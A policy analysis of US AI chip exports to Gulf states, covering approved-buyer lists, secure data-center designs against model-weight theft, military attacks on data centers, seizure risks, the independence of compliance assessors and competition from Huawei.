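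An approved list also shares a weakness with the perimeter security that zero trust replaced, because it grants trust based on a company's identity. NVIDIA had certified Megaspeed before the company came under investigation for smuggling. G42 is much larger and better known, so BIS has more information with which to judge it, but BIS would still need to check G42's conduct after the sale. The rule allows G42 to receive chips at any of its addresses in the UAE, which makes inspection harder.

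Political influence is another concern. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The purchase does not prove that the approval was improper, but BIS decides each case on broad grounds of national security and foreign policy, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company deserved approval.

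### Keeping the most sensitive systems at home

The case for building in the United States is that the owner no longer has to trust a foreign host government. No foreign court can order the operator to let people in, and American police can investigate a theft. Insiders and hackers are still threats, but the owner has more control over who gets near the machines.

Some workloads can still run abroad, and Brookings frames the question as which ones can go to which countries, and under what conditions. Training is the easiest to keep at home because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Inference for ordinary users benefits from being close to them. A company could train its best model in Texas and run a smaller or older one in Abu Dhabi, so that it would lose less in a theft there. But Gulf governments want to train leading models themselves and would probably see this arrangement as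 second-class treatment.

Building at home also has limits. Connecting a large site to the American electricity grid can take years in some areas, and some counties have temporarily banned new data centers. Brookings has not yet worked out which systems should stay at home, and it plans to publish more papers on this over several months. Google's charitable arm funds the Brookings project, and Google is one of the eight American companies on the UAE list.

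For the most valuable trained models, RAND's August 2026 design offers a way to depend less on ordinary access checks. It relies on three techniques:

1. **Partitioning.** The designers divide the site into separate parts, each with only the features it needs. An intruder who breaks into the part that receives questions does not automatically reach the part that holds the weights.
2. **One-way links.** A data diode is a device that lets data travel in only one direction. One common kind has a light source at one end of a fiber and a sensor at the other, with no hardware for sending anything back.
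3. **Formal proof.** Engineers use mathematics to show that a design obeys its specification in every possible case, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tried. RAND would apply this to the most critical components and to the rules for passing data between the separate parts.

An inference site has to send answers out, so it cannot have only inward links. An outward link of 1 megabit a second could carry about 40 answers a second, at 3,000 bytes each, which is enough for a busy emergency service. Sending out a one-terabyte model at that speed would take 93 days, even if the thief used the whole link. The limit would not prevent distillation, which needs only ordinary answers.

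A proof shows only that a design meets its specification, so a design can still pass if it allows something the engineers forgot to forbid. The builders must also follow the design, which is harder to confirm when a foreign contractor does the work. RAND recommends starting detailed design and prototypes now, though a commercial cloud like G42's could hardly work under such restrictions.

### Drones, missiles and seizure

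Access checks don't protect against attacks like the March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's data centers. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had chosen the Bahrain site because the data center there supported American military and intelligence work. A data center's customers can therefore affect whether it is attacked, and a commercial customer may not know that it shares a building with a military one.

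Just Security reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. By then Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March. The Revolutionary Guard also threatened Stargate UAE, the country's flagship AI campus, in a video, though satellite images suggested that construction was continuing.

Operators can reinforce data centers, build them underground, jam drones or install air defenses. Brookings warns that these measures are expensive and may not stop repeated swarms of cheap drones. It also warns that the United States could end up promising to defend data centers abroad because too much of its AI industry depends on them.

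The war has also changed the economics. Just Security assumes a six-month delay in construction, a 10 percent rise in building costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance that costs 0.5 percent of the investment each year. Under these assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn a lower return than one in the United States. The delay seems to matter more than the insurance. A new 100-megawatt site would bring in nearly $200 million a month, so a six-month delay would postpone almost $1.2 billion of revenue, while the insurance would cost $5 million a year for each billion dollars invested.

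Backup sites reduce the harm from an attack but conflict with other protections. If a hospital's AI model also runs in a second country, the service can survive a missile strike on the first site. But the operator then has two copies of the weights to guard, and the host country's data rules may forbid moving patients' records to the second site.

Seizure is a different danger because the chips would still work afterward. If an army or government took over a site, withholding the decryption keys would less reliably protect a model that was already running, since the occupiers would have the servers and plenty of time.

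The owner could not recall the chips themselves. The chips would probably be useful for several years, although the new occupants might struggle to get repairs and replacements. The best deterrent to seizure is probably the host state's desire for the next generation of chips, but that would not deter an invader.

A host government may not need to use force to obtain chips. The July rule lists both G42 and the Emirati armed forces, so G42 could pass chips to the military without a new US license unless the general end-use rules forbade it.

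### A foreign assessor in a national data center

A host state can reasonably object to continuous checks by a firm that Washington approves, because the firm might learn which ministries use the data center, how much computing they need and when they are busy. The United States would probably not let a firm chosen in Abu Dhabi monitor a government data center in Virginia.

This objection is strongest when the assessor can read users' data and weakest when it only counts chips. The host could also appoint its own assessor to work alongside the first. The Emirati government helped design G42's environment, which shows that a host can help write the rules. The host would still have less power than Washington, which controls the supply of chips.

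Alvarez & Marsal argue that verified computing at a site the host country controls is better for the host country's independence. Foreign users lost Anthropic's two newest models overnight in June 2026, and a model running on a country's own servers cannot disappear in the same way if the weights are already there and need no further permission. But if an American company releases the decryption keys at every restart, the US government could order it to stop. This arrangement protects the model owner best but leaves the host most exposed to a cutoff.

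### Who pays the assessor, and who can read the terms

A firm paid by the operator it checks has a reason to be lenient, because it may want to keep the contract or win the next one from a neighboring government. Alvarez & Marsal also lists excessive concentration among the unresolved questions, and its own role in both of the leading projects illustrates the concern.

Environmental auditing offers some evidence on how to reduce this problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists arranged for auditors to be randomly assigned to factories and paid from a common fund, and for some of their readings to be rechecked. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than auditors chosen and paid by the factories, and the factories they audited polluted less. BIS could similarly assign consultants from an approved pool and collect the fees itself. Random assignment would be difficult at first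 because few people have the necessary skills.

The license terms are unpublished, which makes every assessor harder to judge. The Commerce Department said only that the November 2025 requirements were rigorous and that BIS was discussing them with the companies. Outsiders cannot tell whether a consultant visits every day or every six months. They also cannot confirm which protections the UAE lost in July, which weakens both the critics' case and the government's.

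Some details are worth keeping secret, because a published list of camera positions would help a burglar and a company may not want rivals to know its plans. BIS could still publish who may use the chips, how often inspectors check them, what counts as a violation and how many violations inspectors found. Other governments could then offer their own buyers comparable terms, and a company could estimate the cost of compliance before it applied.

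### Would refused buyers turn to Huawei?

Supporters of exports argue that if the United States refuses to sell, buyers will turn to China, and Washington will lose its influence over how they use AI. Alvarez & Marsal cite Huawei's 2025 revenue of more than $127 billion and its plan for a cluster of 500,000 AI processors. In April 2026 Huawei's cloud business began offering AI models in nine more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

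These figures show that Huawei is a serious competitor, but not that its chips could replace American ones for a particular buyer. Its revenue includes sales of phones and telecom equipment. A cloud service in Riyadh would not meet the needs of a university that wants to own a supercomputer, and the paper gives no figure for how many AI processors Huawei could deliver to the Gulf.

Gulf buyers' behavior only partly supports the argument. Emirati officials grew frustrated during the long wait for American chips, but the Gulf investments that Just Security describes as attempts to keep other options open went to France. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, put more money into a data center near Paris with the AI company Mistral, and Saudi Aramco invested in the quantum computing company Pasqal.

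The argument also works better against refusals than against conditions. KAUST accepted what Alvarez & Marsal think may be the most demanding compliance rules ever applied to an AI system, and G42 agreed to conditions in 2025. Very slow or intrusive checks could still drive a buyer away. Saudi Arabia may be a better test, because Humain still needs a license while its Emirati rival does not. If Humain starts buying Chinese processors and gives the license terms as its reason, the case for lighter conditions will be much stronger.
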